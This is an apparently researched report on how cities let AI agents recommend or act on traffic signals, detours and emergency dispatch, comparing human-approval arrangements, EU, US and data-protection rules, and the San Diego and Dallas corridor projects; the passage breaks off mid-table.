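# City AI agents for traffic and public safety: recommendations, actions and human approval

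## What a city AI agent does, and where a person can approve it

A city AI agent is an AI system that helps run a city by pursuing a goal over several steps, and it can use tools, including ones that control equipment such as traffic signals and road signs. Han, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents*, trace such agents back to rule-based programs of the early 1980s, among them SCOOT and SCATS, which adjust signal timings from sensor readings in cities around the world. Programs that learn by trial and error spread from about 2015. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, researchers began to build urban agents on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can read sensor data, look up regulations, run simulations, write reports and send commands that switch traffic signals.

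Dulko's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2026 briefing from the American Planning Association, reports that most government deployments of AI agents are still experimental or narrow. Many cities instead use decision support systems, which analyse conditions and propose responses to an operator, or camera systems that only flag offences.

Whatever the technology, how much control a city has handed over depends on what the AI may do by itself and what it may only recommend, which decisions are serious enough to need a person's approval, and whether the person approving them can catch an error. Which decisions count as serious is partly a legal matter. A high-impact decision is, broadly, one that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, though European and US law test for this differently.

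### One crash, from detection to review

Suppose two cars collide on an urban expressway during the evening peak and block a lane. The Jiangsu Internet Association's *高快速路交通管控智能体系统应用指南* (2026), a Chinese industry-group standard for traffic agents on expressways, describes most of what the software should do next.

The system detects incidents using cameras, radar and unusual vehicle tracks. The standard sets a minimum accuracy for crashes of 90% in clear daylight and 80% at night or in bad weather, with a warning within 30 seconds. During diagnosis, the system grades the incident on a three-level scale, with major crashes and hazardous spills at the top level. It also estimates how far the queue will spread and how long recovery will take, and simulates different responses.

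The proposal is a response plan of coordinated measures, such as a detour, new signal timings on nearby roads and messages on the signs. At the approval step, an authorised person accepts, changes or refuses the plan. Execution involves sending commands to signals and signs, and sending people to the scene. Some work at the scene is now automatic too. On Shanghai's elevated roads, police drones photograph number plates and damage, and the average time to clear vehicles after an accident has fallen from ten minutes to four, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025). The last step is a review, based on a report of how staff handled the event and on logs that operators are to keep for at least a year under the Jiangsu standard.

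The standard covers approval less thoroughly than any other step. It requires that staff can intervene manually and that their changes to the signals take effect within five seconds, but it does not require anyone to approve a change beforehand. Signal timings should adapt within ten seconds of a change in the traffic data, while the people responsible should be notified of an incident within a minute of the warning, so the lights can change before anyone on duty has heard about a crash.

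A person can check the agent's work at several stages, and the errors they can correct depend on the stage. An operator who checks the camera image straight after the alert can dismiss a false alarm, but doesn't yet know about the detour. An operator who approves the response plan can notice that the detour passes a school at closing time, if they have enough time and their screen shows the school. Someone who watches the plan being carried out can stop it, but by then some drivers have followed the signs. A reviewer the next morning can only correct the settings for future crashes, and depends on what the system recorded. The standard lists fields for a control command's device, content, time and result, but not for its approver, although a separate log records who operated the system.

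### Recommendations, actions and four arrangements

A recommendation changes nothing until a person or another system acts on it. An action is a change the system makes itself, such as posting a speed limit, changing a signal plan or sending a dispatch order. A detour is a recommendation when the system shows it on an operator's screen, and an action when the system posts it on the signs above the road. If a second program carries out every recommendation automatically, the two programs together are taking actions, even if the first program's output is described as a recommendation in its manual.

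Cities combine recommendation, action and human consent in four main ways. For the evening crash they differ as follows.

| Arrangement | What happens to the detour | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | The software displays the detour; staff who agree with it set the signs themselves | Nothing changes |
| Prior approval | The software holds the detour ready and starts it once an authorised person says yes | Nothing changes |
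| Veto window | The software announces the detour and starts it after a set time, say two minutes, unless a person stops it | The detour starts |
| Action within limits | The software starts the detour at once, choosing among routes that engineers cleared beforehand | The detour is already running |

Recommendation only and prior approval look alike to the operator, since in both nothing happens without a person's approval. Under recommendation only, however, the software may have no connection to the signs, so a fault in it can affect the road only if a person acts on its output. Prior approval requires that connection and relies on a permission setting to stop the software from acting without approval. A city can later relax that setting without installing anything.

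With a veto window, the agent's proposal goes ahead unless an operator objects in time, so silence counts as approval rather than refusal. An operator who doesn't respond to a proposed detour because they are on the phone with an ambulance crew has, in effect, agreed to it.

When an agent acts within limits, people approve the limits in advance and leave individual cases to the software. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, mentions a rule that could serve as such a limit. The city's standards give a 45-foot crosswalk at least 20 seconds of crossing time, regardless of how many cars are moving alongside it. A program that respects this minimum can adjust green time all day and still leave slow walkers time to cross. The traffic agent that Dulko describes also works within safety and policy limits.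 It reads live conditions, forecasts the results of several options, lengthens or shortens a green phase, watches what happens, and keeps or reverses the change. Dulko leaves it to public agencies to set the limits, and they must also decide when human review is necessary and how overrides work.

### Shanghai: signals set directly, street changes proposed

Shanghai's traffic police run one of the largest systems of this type. They began a pilot in March 2025 with a language model trained on traffic-control knowledge, and officers and signal engineers corrected it over 48 rounds of tuning. According to Yang's (2026) report on a police briefing, congestion alerts then took five to ten seconds instead of five to ten minutes, and new signal plans reached the street in real time instead of after one or two weeks.

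By July 2026 the police had turned the model into an agent. *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says the AI has taken over traffic lights, adjusting them to congestion and coordinating them with the next junction downstream. A deputy head of the police technology unit told Xinhua that the earlier model could produce only signal plans, whereas the agent also proposes lane changes and ways to reorganise signals across a whole area. It was running at more than 1,200 junctions, where average speeds had risen by 4.1%, on 15 road sections, where they had risen by 14.3%, and in five areas, where they had risen by 12%. Xinhua names no source for these gains and quotes no officials except traffic-police officers, so the figures are best treated as the police's own.

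The reported speed increases also vary enough to call for caution. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) gave a rise of 12.9% for the first 360 junctions. Six months later the junction figure was 4.1%. In December 2026, Zhou's *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源* (2026) quoted a police officer who put it at 11.9% for more than 1,800 junctions, with 13.4% for 21 road sections and 10.6% for six areas. None of these reports explains the fall and recovery. The January figure of 12.9% at least rests on data from outside navigation companies, but the average speeds Yang gives for it, 21.87 and 24.53 kilometres per hour, work out to a rise of 12.2%. A different way of averaging might account for the gap. Without knowing the hours measured, the comparison period and how the junctions were chosen, nobody outside the police can check how much of the improvement came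 from the AI.

The roles of the agent and the police are clearer than the results. Around Wujiaochang, a shopping district next to two universities, the agent traced recurring jams to a cycle lane that was too narrow and to poor coordination between two sets of lights. It suggested widening the lane and holding back right-turning cars with a red light whenever the queue of cycles grew long. The traffic police then drew up the control plan, which included clearing the downstream junction 12 seconds before releasing traffic towards it. Zhou reports that evening-peak alerts about conflicts between cars and cycles fell from more than 300 a day to just over 20.

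The agent acts on signal timings and recommends changes to the street. This division depends at least as much on what software can control as on the stakes, since software can change a green phase with a command but repainting a lane takes a road crew. The published accounts don't mention an officer who approves each new timing before it takes effect, or describe the limits within which the agent may change one.

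Beijing's Chaoyang district has automated even the review of new traffic-signal timings. In Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), the supplier describes five cooperating agents at 62 junctions, which handle coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation. The control agent issues the new timings and the evaluation agent assesses them, which the supplier calls a closed loop.

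### Green Light: suggestions that engineers carry out

Google's Green Light addresses much the same problem but isn't connected to the lights. It infers a junction's current timing from the movement of phones that use Google Maps, looks for a better timing, and posts a suggestion on a dashboard, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. City engineers accept or reject the suggestion. Google Research's *Green Light* reports that making an accepted change can take as little as five minutes. Google uploads a report on the effects two weeks later.

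Google's Green Light project started in 2023 and now has about 20 participating cities, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Vancouver joined on 17 July 2026 on strict terms: the suggestions are advisory, Google gets no link to the signal system, and the city does not share its existing timing plans. Google claims the project could cut stops by up to 30% and emissions by up to 10% at junctions. Those figures are upper limits from early data, and most of the first 70 junctions had no adaptive signals beforehand, which makes a large gain easier, as Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* notes.

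Boston offers better evidence because the city had the traffic-data company INRIX evaluate the changes. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports an average of 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops at newly retimed junctions. Boston has since applied suggestions at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions, with delay down by 13% on average. It reversed the changes at about a third of the locations because they had not helped or had made things worse.

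According to Franklin-Hodge's account for the Eno Center for Transportation, engineers' approval catches two kinds of problem. Green Light sometimes deduces the wrong sequence of signal phases, especially where many streets meet, and an engineer who knows the junction can see the mistake. Engineers also weigh things the software leaves out. For example, a longer signal cycle near a train station may help cars but keep a crowd of pedestrians waiting. However, engineers had approved all the changes that Boston later reversed, and the city found that those timings did not work only by measuring the results afterwards.

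Green Light has time for both checks because it deals with jams that recur every day. A two-week report would arrive long after a crash is over. Shanghai's agent works in seconds, and at that speed a city must choose between a very quick approval and none.

### Approval that catches nothing

Human approval is useful only if the reviewer would reject a bad recommendation. A rubber stamp is an approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the recommendation was right. It can result from haste or from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Researchers have studied this bias in experiments on people who review machine recommendations. An operator with automation bias may send a patrol car in response to a crash alert even when a camera image on another screen shows an empty road.

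Two numbers describe how such a review is going, and people misread both.

Shanghai's model at first flagged cars that were giving way to pedestrians as a traffic jam. Police collected more than 6,000 typical cases of vehicles held up at junctions and retrained the model, and the accuracy of its alerts rose from 84.4% to 96.7%, Yang reports. If accuracy here means the share of alerts that were correct, the share that were false alarms fell from 15.6% to 3.3%.

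A detector that performs well in tests can still produce a high share of false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 short video clips show a crash. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the other clips will raise about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false. Operators who find no crash in more than nine of every ten alerts may well stop looking closely.

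The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject. Suppose operators approve 98 of 100 response plans and reject two. The override rate is 2% whether those two were the only bad plans or there were 20 bad plans and the operators missed 18. The rate alone is therefore not proof of either a good system or inattentive staff.

High rates are also hard to interpret. Scientific American reports that engineers in Manchester often ignored Green Light's suggestions because they had deliberately set many lights to favour buses or to keep through traffic out of residential areas. The software's calculations may have been correct, but it was designed to reduce stops for cars, which was not the city's priority at those lights.

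To tell whether reviewers approve recommendations because they are good or because no one is checking them carefully, a city has to find out how many of the approved ones were wrong. Boston does this by measuring traffic after each change. Where results are harder to measure, a supervisor can slip plans with known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers send back.

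## How European and US rules decide which decisions are high impact

A person can check only so many recommendations in a shift, so someone has to decide which ones need checking. Legal rules determine part of that choice. The test under the EU's AI Act is what a system is for, under a US federal memorandum it is how far a decision rests on the AI's output, and under European data protection law it is how a decision affects one identifiable person. A single city action can count as high impact under one of these tests but not under the other two.

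### The AI Act and its delayed start

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and attaches duties to a longer list of "high-risk" uses, which cities may still adopt. The provider, usually the company that built the system, must test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, here the city or its police, must assign people to oversee it. Most of the high-risk uses that matter to cities appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The duties don't apply to uses outside that list, however serious their effects, unless the AI is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates.

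None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the delay as the law's most consequential change. Under the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that installs a traffic agent in October 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before it has to comply.

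The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, gives the fullest account of what the list covers. It discusses dozens of examples, including several from city streets and police control rooms. A companion chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

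### Traffic lights: control counts, advice does not

Annex III covers AI that serves as a "safety component" in the management and operation of road traffic. Under the European Commission's draft, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly is high-risk, but a platform that analyses traffic to improve its flow without directly triggering any change is not. In an EU city, Shanghai's agent would probably be high-risk because it sets the lights itself, while Google's Green Light probably would not be, because engineers set them.

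Under the Omnibus, AI used solely for performance optimisation or other purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is one regardless of its stated purpose. A program that can cut a pedestrian phase short would therefore seem to qualify, even if its supplier says it only reduces delay. The supplier could still argue that a backup would prevent the harm, which assessors should consider under the Commission's draft. Many signal cabinets contain a separate device that stops two conflicting streams of traffic from getting a green light together, but that device would not detect a crossing time that was too short for a slow walker.

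The larger gap is that, on the Commission's reading, traffic AI is high-risk only when its operator is a "critical entity", a body that its national government has designated under a 2022 directive on essential services. The draft also leaves out traffic management that is not an essential part of a public body's general activity, which could exclude an ordinary town council. The same software could be high-risk in a capital but unregulated in a neighbouring suburb. Residents might not be able to find out which applies, because the operator does not have to tell even its supplier that it has been designated.

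Some of the draft's examples are hard to reconcile. It classifies a real-time translation tool that helps control-centre staff talk to drivers as high-risk, but not software that recommends new timings for every traffic light in the city, even if the engineers accept every recommendation.

### Emergency calls and dispatch: advice counts too

Annex III treats emergencies more strictly. It covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, and AI that dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or decides the order in which to dispatch them. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that listens to waiting calls and alerts the call-taker to a life-threatening one is high-risk, even though the call-taker still decides what to do. A tool that only transcribes a poor-quality call and picks out keywords is not high-risk, because it leaves the evaluation to the call-taker.

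In the draft's wildfire examples, a system's classification depends largely on its output. Software that only models where a fire may spread falls outside the list. Software that also clearly recommends where to send crews is high-risk, even though staff make the final decision. A third system offers "preparatory intelligence" on which resources to prioritise, which analysts and a commander then evaluate and confirm. The Commission treats this system as on the list but exempt. In a control room, the difference between preparatory intelligence and a clear recommendation may depend mainly on how a suggestion is worded on screen.

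The rules treat a recommendation to retime a traffic light differently from a recommendation to send a fire engine, though a person must act on either before anything happens. The stakes justify some of the difference. A poor signal plan can run for a week before anyone reverses it, and usually it only causes some delay, while a fire engine sent to the wrong address may be needed elsewhere within minutes.

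### Police tools: five uses on the list, many off it

For law enforcement, Annex III lists AI that assesses a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim of crime, works as a lie detector, evaluates the reliability of evidence, or profiles people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes. Other entries cover some biometric systems, such as face recognition.

Much of the AI that police use on city streets is on neither list. The Commission's draft says that several tools would not generally be high-risk under the law enforcement entry: number-plate readers looking for particular vehicles, cameras that detect speeding or phone use at the wheel, weapon detectors, gunshot detectors, and software that flags unusual movements. The reason given is that these tools detect objects, sounds or behaviour and do not evaluate a particular person. Crime maps that score neighbourhoods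 are excluded for a similar reason.

A tool can move onto the list when its use changes. The draft says that a system which raises an alert without any emergency call is covered by the dispatch entry only if its purpose includes deciding when or where to send responders. By that logic, a gunshot detector that marks a location on a map is not on the list until it also assigns a patrol car to go there. Likewise, a number-plate reader that searches for a stolen van only identifies a vehicle. Software that uses the same records to infer from a driver's journeys that they are probably a drug courier is profiling that driver.

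Administrative offences fall outside the law enforcement entry. A national government cannot exclude an offence from that entry just by calling it administrative, because EU courts also look at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

### The exception for narrow and preparatory tasks

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can still avoid the high-risk duties if it does one of four limited jobs. It may perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, prepare for an assessment that someone else will make, or detect patterns in past decisions, provided it does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. The provider decides whether the exception applies but must still register the system. The Omnibus has shortened the register entry, which no longer has to include a summary of the provider's reasons.

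In emergency dispatch, a program that files incoming reports under fixed headings and removes duplicates performs a procedural task. If it ranks the reports or labels some less useful, it makes a value judgement and loses the exception. Finding the relevant rules for the dispatcher counts as preparatory work, but recommending that two ambulances go to a particular address does not, because the Commission considers a specific recommendation on a case to play a decisive role in the decision.

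The third job on the list could help a city detect approvals given without real review. An audit program that compares a dispatcher's past approvals and points out inconsistent ones could qualify, provided that it makes no recommendations on live cases and doesn't evaluate the dispatcher personally.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. Even a small sorting tool remains high-risk if it does this as part of a listed use.

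A supplier also cannot obtain the exception by promising that a person will approve the output. The Commission's draft states that human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed, and that adding a reviewer is not enough to make a listed system low-risk. The draft also treats linked components as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, and names AI agents as an example. So a supplier could not split an agent into a call sorter, a ranking program and a dispatcher and claim the exception for the sorter.

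### What the Act requires of human oversight

Articles 14 and 26 set out the oversight duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 mainly covers design. A system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

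Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, half the minimum in the Jiangsu standard for expressway agents.

Neither article requires prior approval of each action. A traffic agent could satisfy both by acting within limits while a trained operator watches with a stop button within reach, or by giving the operator time to veto an action before it takes effect. The only firm rule about approval applies to biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm most matches before anyone acts on them.

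The Act also does not require a city to test whether oversight works, for example by measuring how many faulty recommendations its reviewers catch. An operator who understands automation bias can still approve a bad detour at the end of a long shift.

### The US memorandum: how much rests on the output

The US federal government uses a different test. In April 2025, the director of the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights and privacy, access to government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure or public safety.

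The memorandum does not explain how heavily a decision must rely on an AI's output for that output to be a principal basis, but it does say that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An officer who sends a car to every address the software suggests is presumably using its output as a principal basis, even though the officer gives the order. If the officer also listens to the caller and checks a camera, an agency could argue that the output was only one of several inputs.

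To limit such arguments, the memorandum lists uses that are presumed high-impact. They include the safety-critical functions of emergency services and traffic control systems. In law enforcement, the list covers identifying suspects, forecasting crime, tracking private vehicles over time in public spaces, and detecting weapons or violent activity. The US list is considerably broader here than the AI Act's law enforcement entry, which excludes weapon detection and crime maps under the Commission's draft.

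An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition. If the use is high-impact, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- assess its impact, with a review by someone who did not help develop it;
- monitor it for harm and declining performance;
- train its operators;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
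- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal;
- let users and the public comment on it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. As under the AI Act, human oversight does not always require a person to approve an action in advance. Vought gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm and cannot practicably wait for a person. The agency must still determine who is accountable for the mechanism.

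Agencies can avoid the practices in two ways. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of them for a system if complying would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver each year, report it to the budget office and publish a summary as far as the law and government policy allow. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but drivers at a junction usually can't. The pilot exemption matters because, as Dulko found, most government AI agents are still experimental or narrow.

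The memorandum binds federal executive agencies, not cities. Its definition of an agency expressly excludes the government of the District of Columbia, so in Washington it covers AI that the US Park Police use but not AI that the city's own police use. It also creates no rights that the public can enforce.

Cities have had to write their own rules. In 2023, San José led the creation of the GovAI Coalition, which shares template policies and a standard fact sheet for suppliers to describe their AI. Local governments can adopt these voluntarily. Seattle requires its city council to approve many surveillance technologies before departments use them. This gives elected politicians the decision, but they approve a technology once and do not see what it later recommends.

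### Data protection law: one decision about one person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Such decisions are lawful only if they are authorised by law, necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent, and they must come with safeguards. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work on criminal offences.

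In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a city to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" at the end. In case C-634/21, the German credit agency SCHUFA had scored how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender had then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency had not refused the loan.

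The case was about contracts, so applying it to a city means extending the court's reasoning. Suppose a contractor's software scored drivers on the probability that they were uninsured, and officers stopped nearly everyone above a threshold. By the court's reasoning, the score would already be the decision, and the officers would only be carrying it out.

Proving that officers draw strongly on a score is hard, because a low override rate alone does not show whether they check the score. A court would need to know what else they looked at, how long they took and what they did when the score was wrong.

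Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. The Act now allows most significant automated decisions, as long as the person affected can learn about the decision, contest it and have a human intervene. The general ban remains mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

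Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the AI Act's high-risk list or rule out high-impact status under the US memorandum. Under data protection law, however, a decision falls outside the special rules on automated decisions if a reviewer is genuinely involved. Cities therefore have the most to gain from a reviewer in name only there, so the quality of the review matters most under that law.

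### Eight city actions under three tests

The table applies the tests to eight actions. Its entries are based on the assumptions that the AI either carries out the action or provides the main reason for it, and that any road authority involved is a designated critical entity. The US column shows how the rules would apply if a federal agency took the city's place. A court could reach a different conclusion on several of the entries.

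| Action | EU AI Act | US memorandum | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retime a signal by five seconds | High-risk if the software sets the light itself | High-impact if the change is safety-critical | Does not apply |
| Lower a speed limit | Probably high-risk if the software posts the limit | Probably high-impact | Does not apply |
| Send a detour down a residential street | Unclear; depends on whether a failure would endanger people | Unclear, for the same reason | Does not apply |
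| Close a motorway | Probably high-risk if the software closes it | High-impact | Does not apply |
| Order an evacuation | Apparently not on the list, unless the software also sends crews | High-impact | Does not normally apply |
| Issue a traffic fine | Camera enforcement is generally not on the list | Unclear | Applies unless a person is meaningfully involved |
| Send armed officers | High-risk, even as a recommendation | High-impact | Applies only if the decision concerns an identifiable person |
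| Stop a person | High-risk if the software profiles them | High-impact if it identifies suspects, tracks vehicles or detects weapons | Can apply if the officer merely follows the output |

The rules come closest to agreeing on the armed dispatch. The evacuation order could empty thousands of homes, yet the AI Act's list has no entry for it. The Commission's draft counts organisations that carry out evacuations among the emergency services, so the list covers software that decides where to send their crews, but apparently not software used to recommend to the mayor which streets to empty. Data protection law does not help either, because the order applies to everyone in an area and usually involves no decision about an individual.

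A traffic fine is much less serious, but data protection law clearly covers it because it has a legal effect on a named person. It is less clear whether a fine falls under the US memorandum, because the definition there covers rights, privacy, safety and access to services, and a modest fine does not fit easily under any of them.

Whether the rules treat a police stop as high impact depends on what prompted it. If a camera wrongly identifies an umbrella as a rifle and officers stop the man carrying it, the US presumption applies because the software detects weapons. The AI Act's law enforcement entry does not apply, because the software detected an object rather than evaluating a person, though that distinction makes little difference to the man who was stopped.

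### Harms too small to count

All three tests can miss harm that is spread in small amounts across many people. Suppose an agent makes pedestrians wait five seconds longer at 1,000 junctions, and 2,000 people cross at each junction every day. Together they lose 10 million seconds, or nearly 2,800 hours, a day. Nobody would call a five-second wait a significant effect on a person's rights, and no pedestrian has a decision to appeal.

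One evening of diverted traffic is a nuisance, but if the agent chooses the same residential street after every crash because the street has spare capacity, the same families get the noise and danger each time. An operator who approves the detours one by one may never notice the pattern, because each may be reasonable on its own.

The monitoring that the AI Act and the memorandum require could reveal some of this, but it is required only once a system has been classed as high-risk or high-impact. Even then, the AI Act exempts infrastructure systems, including traffic control, from the fundamental rights impact assessment that public bodies must carry out for most other Annex III uses. A city that wants to know whom its signal timings disadvantage will have to add up the delays and detours by neighbourhood itself.

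### Should a city classify the use or the single action?

The AI Act classifies a system by its intended use, before it handles any cases, so a city knows its duties when it writes the contract and can test the whole system before it goes live. Classification by use also works better for agents, which can reach a serious result through a series of minor steps. An agent that shortens one green phase, lengthens another and changes a sign may have closed a road in practice without issuing a "close road" command.

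Classifying by use has a weakness, because one use can include very different actions. A signal agent may add five seconds to a green light at three in the morning and hold back a whole district's traffic for an ambulance convoy that afternoon. If every action needed approval because the use was high-risk, operators would soon approve requests without checking them. With 1,200 junctions, roughly the number Shanghai had in July 2026, an agent that changed the signals at each one every ten minutes would send its operators two requests a second.

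Classifying by action directs attention to the cases that deserve it and takes account of context. Cutting five seconds from the crossing time matters little where pedestrians have time to spare, but a great deal if it takes a 45-foot crosswalk below Boston's 20-second minimum. But someone has to recognise a serious action before it happens. If the agent judges whether a detour is minor, the mistake that makes the detour dangerous may also make it look minor. For example, an agent whose map is missing a new school would send traffic past it without asking for approval.

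The two approaches suit different safeguards. Testing, logging and monitoring should depend on what the system is used for, since they have to be in place before anyone knows which actions will matter. Prior approval should be triggered by specific actions, such as any road closure, any crossing time below the minimum or any dispatch of armed officers. People should set these triggers in advance, and separate software should enforce them. The triggers can also include cumulative limits. For example, requiring a person's approval for a third detour down the same street in a month would catch a pattern that isn't visible in any single request.

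## San Diego and Dallas: what happens when nobody answers an approval request

Software that asks people for approval needs a timeout default, a rule that treats a request as refused or approved if nobody answers within a set time.

Two US road corridors provide an early record of how agencies handled approval requests. In 2006 the US Department of Transportation began a program on "integrated corridor management", which means running a freeway, the streets beside it and the local buses and trains as one system. Its two demonstration sites were 21 miles of Interstate 15 in San Diego County and 28 miles of US-75 running north from Dallas. Both went live in spring 2013 with decision support systems that used simulation and hand-written rules to recommend response plans to several agencies at once. Other states have since built on the idea, including Tennessee on Interstate 24, according to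 the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021).

### How a plan reached the agencies

No agency in San Diego could carry out a detour alone. Caltrans, the state transportation department, ran the freeway's message signs, the ramp meters that limit how fast cars join, and the traffic lights where ramps meet local streets. The cities of San Diego, Poway and Escondido ran the lights on their own streets, and two transit agencies ran the buses.

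*San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System* (Dion and Skabardonis, 2015) describes how the software put a plan together. It compared traffic with what was normal for that day and hour, and asked an operator to confirm any unusual event. It then checked which signs, signals and ramp meters were available, assembled several plans from them, and simulated the next hour under each plan and with no plan. Each plan's score was the percentage by which it would cut delay, measured per person so that a full bus counted more than a car. For one crash expected to block four lanes for three hours, the software tested five plans. The best would have cut delay by 0.29%, and two others would have increased it by 5.2% and 3.87%.

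At first the software calculated the score across the whole corridor, and the percentages were so small that operators often ignored the recommendations. The team then counted only the roads near the incident, plus any others where the simulation showed a noticeable change. This made plans easier to compare, but the same plan could now score higher without saving drivers any more time.

The best plan went to every agency whose equipment it would use. All of them had to agree, and one refusal was enough to reject the plan or put it on hold.

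Dallas relied more on plans that people had written beforehand. *Dallas Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Project* (Miller, Bouattoura and colleagues, 2015) reports that the agencies had approved more than 400. The agencies divided the freeway into sections and prepared up to four plans for each. The mildest plan sent traffic a short way along the frontage road beside the freeway. It applied when a crash affected at least one lane, freeway speeds fell below 30 mph, the queue was half a mile to a mile long, and traffic on the frontage road was still moving at more than 20 mph. The strongest plan added a parallel avenue and the light-rail line, and required at least two affected lanes and a queue of four miles.

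The Texas transportation department controlled the freeway signs in Dallas, and the regional transit agency, DART, ran the trains and buses. The cities and the toll authority worked from their own control rooms. When the rules selected a plan, a coordinator from DART approved or rejected it before the other agencies received it.

### San Diego turns silence into approval

The San Diego software offered four settings for each type of equipment: never use it, use it without asking, ask and treat silence as a refusal, or ask and treat silence as approval. The last setting is a veto window. Dion and Skabardonis give five minutes as an example of how long the software might wait.

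The agencies introduced the system gradually. For the first two months operators only watched, and for the next two they approved commands that the software did not send. Approved commands began to reach the road in July 2013. When the system officially opened in March 2014, unanswered requests counted as refusals, so that every operator would have to review the recommendations. The team changed the setting that same month so that unanswered requests counted as approvals. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Sites* explains that, within a few months of deployment, the agencies were comfortable enough with the system to let plans start automatically after the timeout.

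Growing trust was probably only part of the reason for the switch. The team's activation schedule had always included it as the second step, followed by fully automatic approval. The agencies also had little experience with official operation. In one week of April 2014, just after the change, the system recorded 35 events and did not develop a plan for any of them.

The team also lowered the score a plan needed to run. The minimum fell from a 25% cut in delay to 18% and then 8% in May 2014, to 7% in March 2015 and to 6% that May. The team wanted to put more plans into use and measure their effects. Even so, most plans scored between −5 and +5, so very few ran. After a crash in Escondido in March 2015, the two plans with reported scores would have cut delay by 3.9% and 1.4%, and neither took effect. Some team members did not want to go below 6% because they feared frequent responses would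 disrupt the corridor.

In practice, the minimum score stopped far more plans than the operators could have. Lowering that minimum while treating silence as approval let plans with smaller expected benefits start with less human review.

The score could also be wrong. Fewer cars pass a detector just beyond a crash because the crash holds them back, but in November 2014 engineers discovered that a data service was labelling these low counts as faulty. The software replaced them with historical figures, which made the scores swing sharply. For about eight months, a plan could have passed the minimum on a wrong score and started because nobody answered. An operator who looked only at the score would have missed the problem too.

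Dallas made a smaller change. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the project team decided to drop the coordinator's approval and send plans straight to the agencies. The final report by Miller and colleagues still describes the coordinator approving or rejecting plans, so it is unclear when the step ended in practice. The change removed a check by someone who saw the whole plan, but the agencies still had to act on each plan themselves, so an unanswered request still did not count as approval.

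### How many plans would nobody review?

Suppose a plan needs three agencies, and each has a 0.6 probability of reviewing it in time, independently of the others. The probability that none of them does is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If each agency's probability is only 0.2, this rises to 51.2%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how often the default for unanswered requests could decide what happens to a plan.

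| Chance that each agency reviews in time | No agency reviews | At least one agency is silent | One particular agency is silent |
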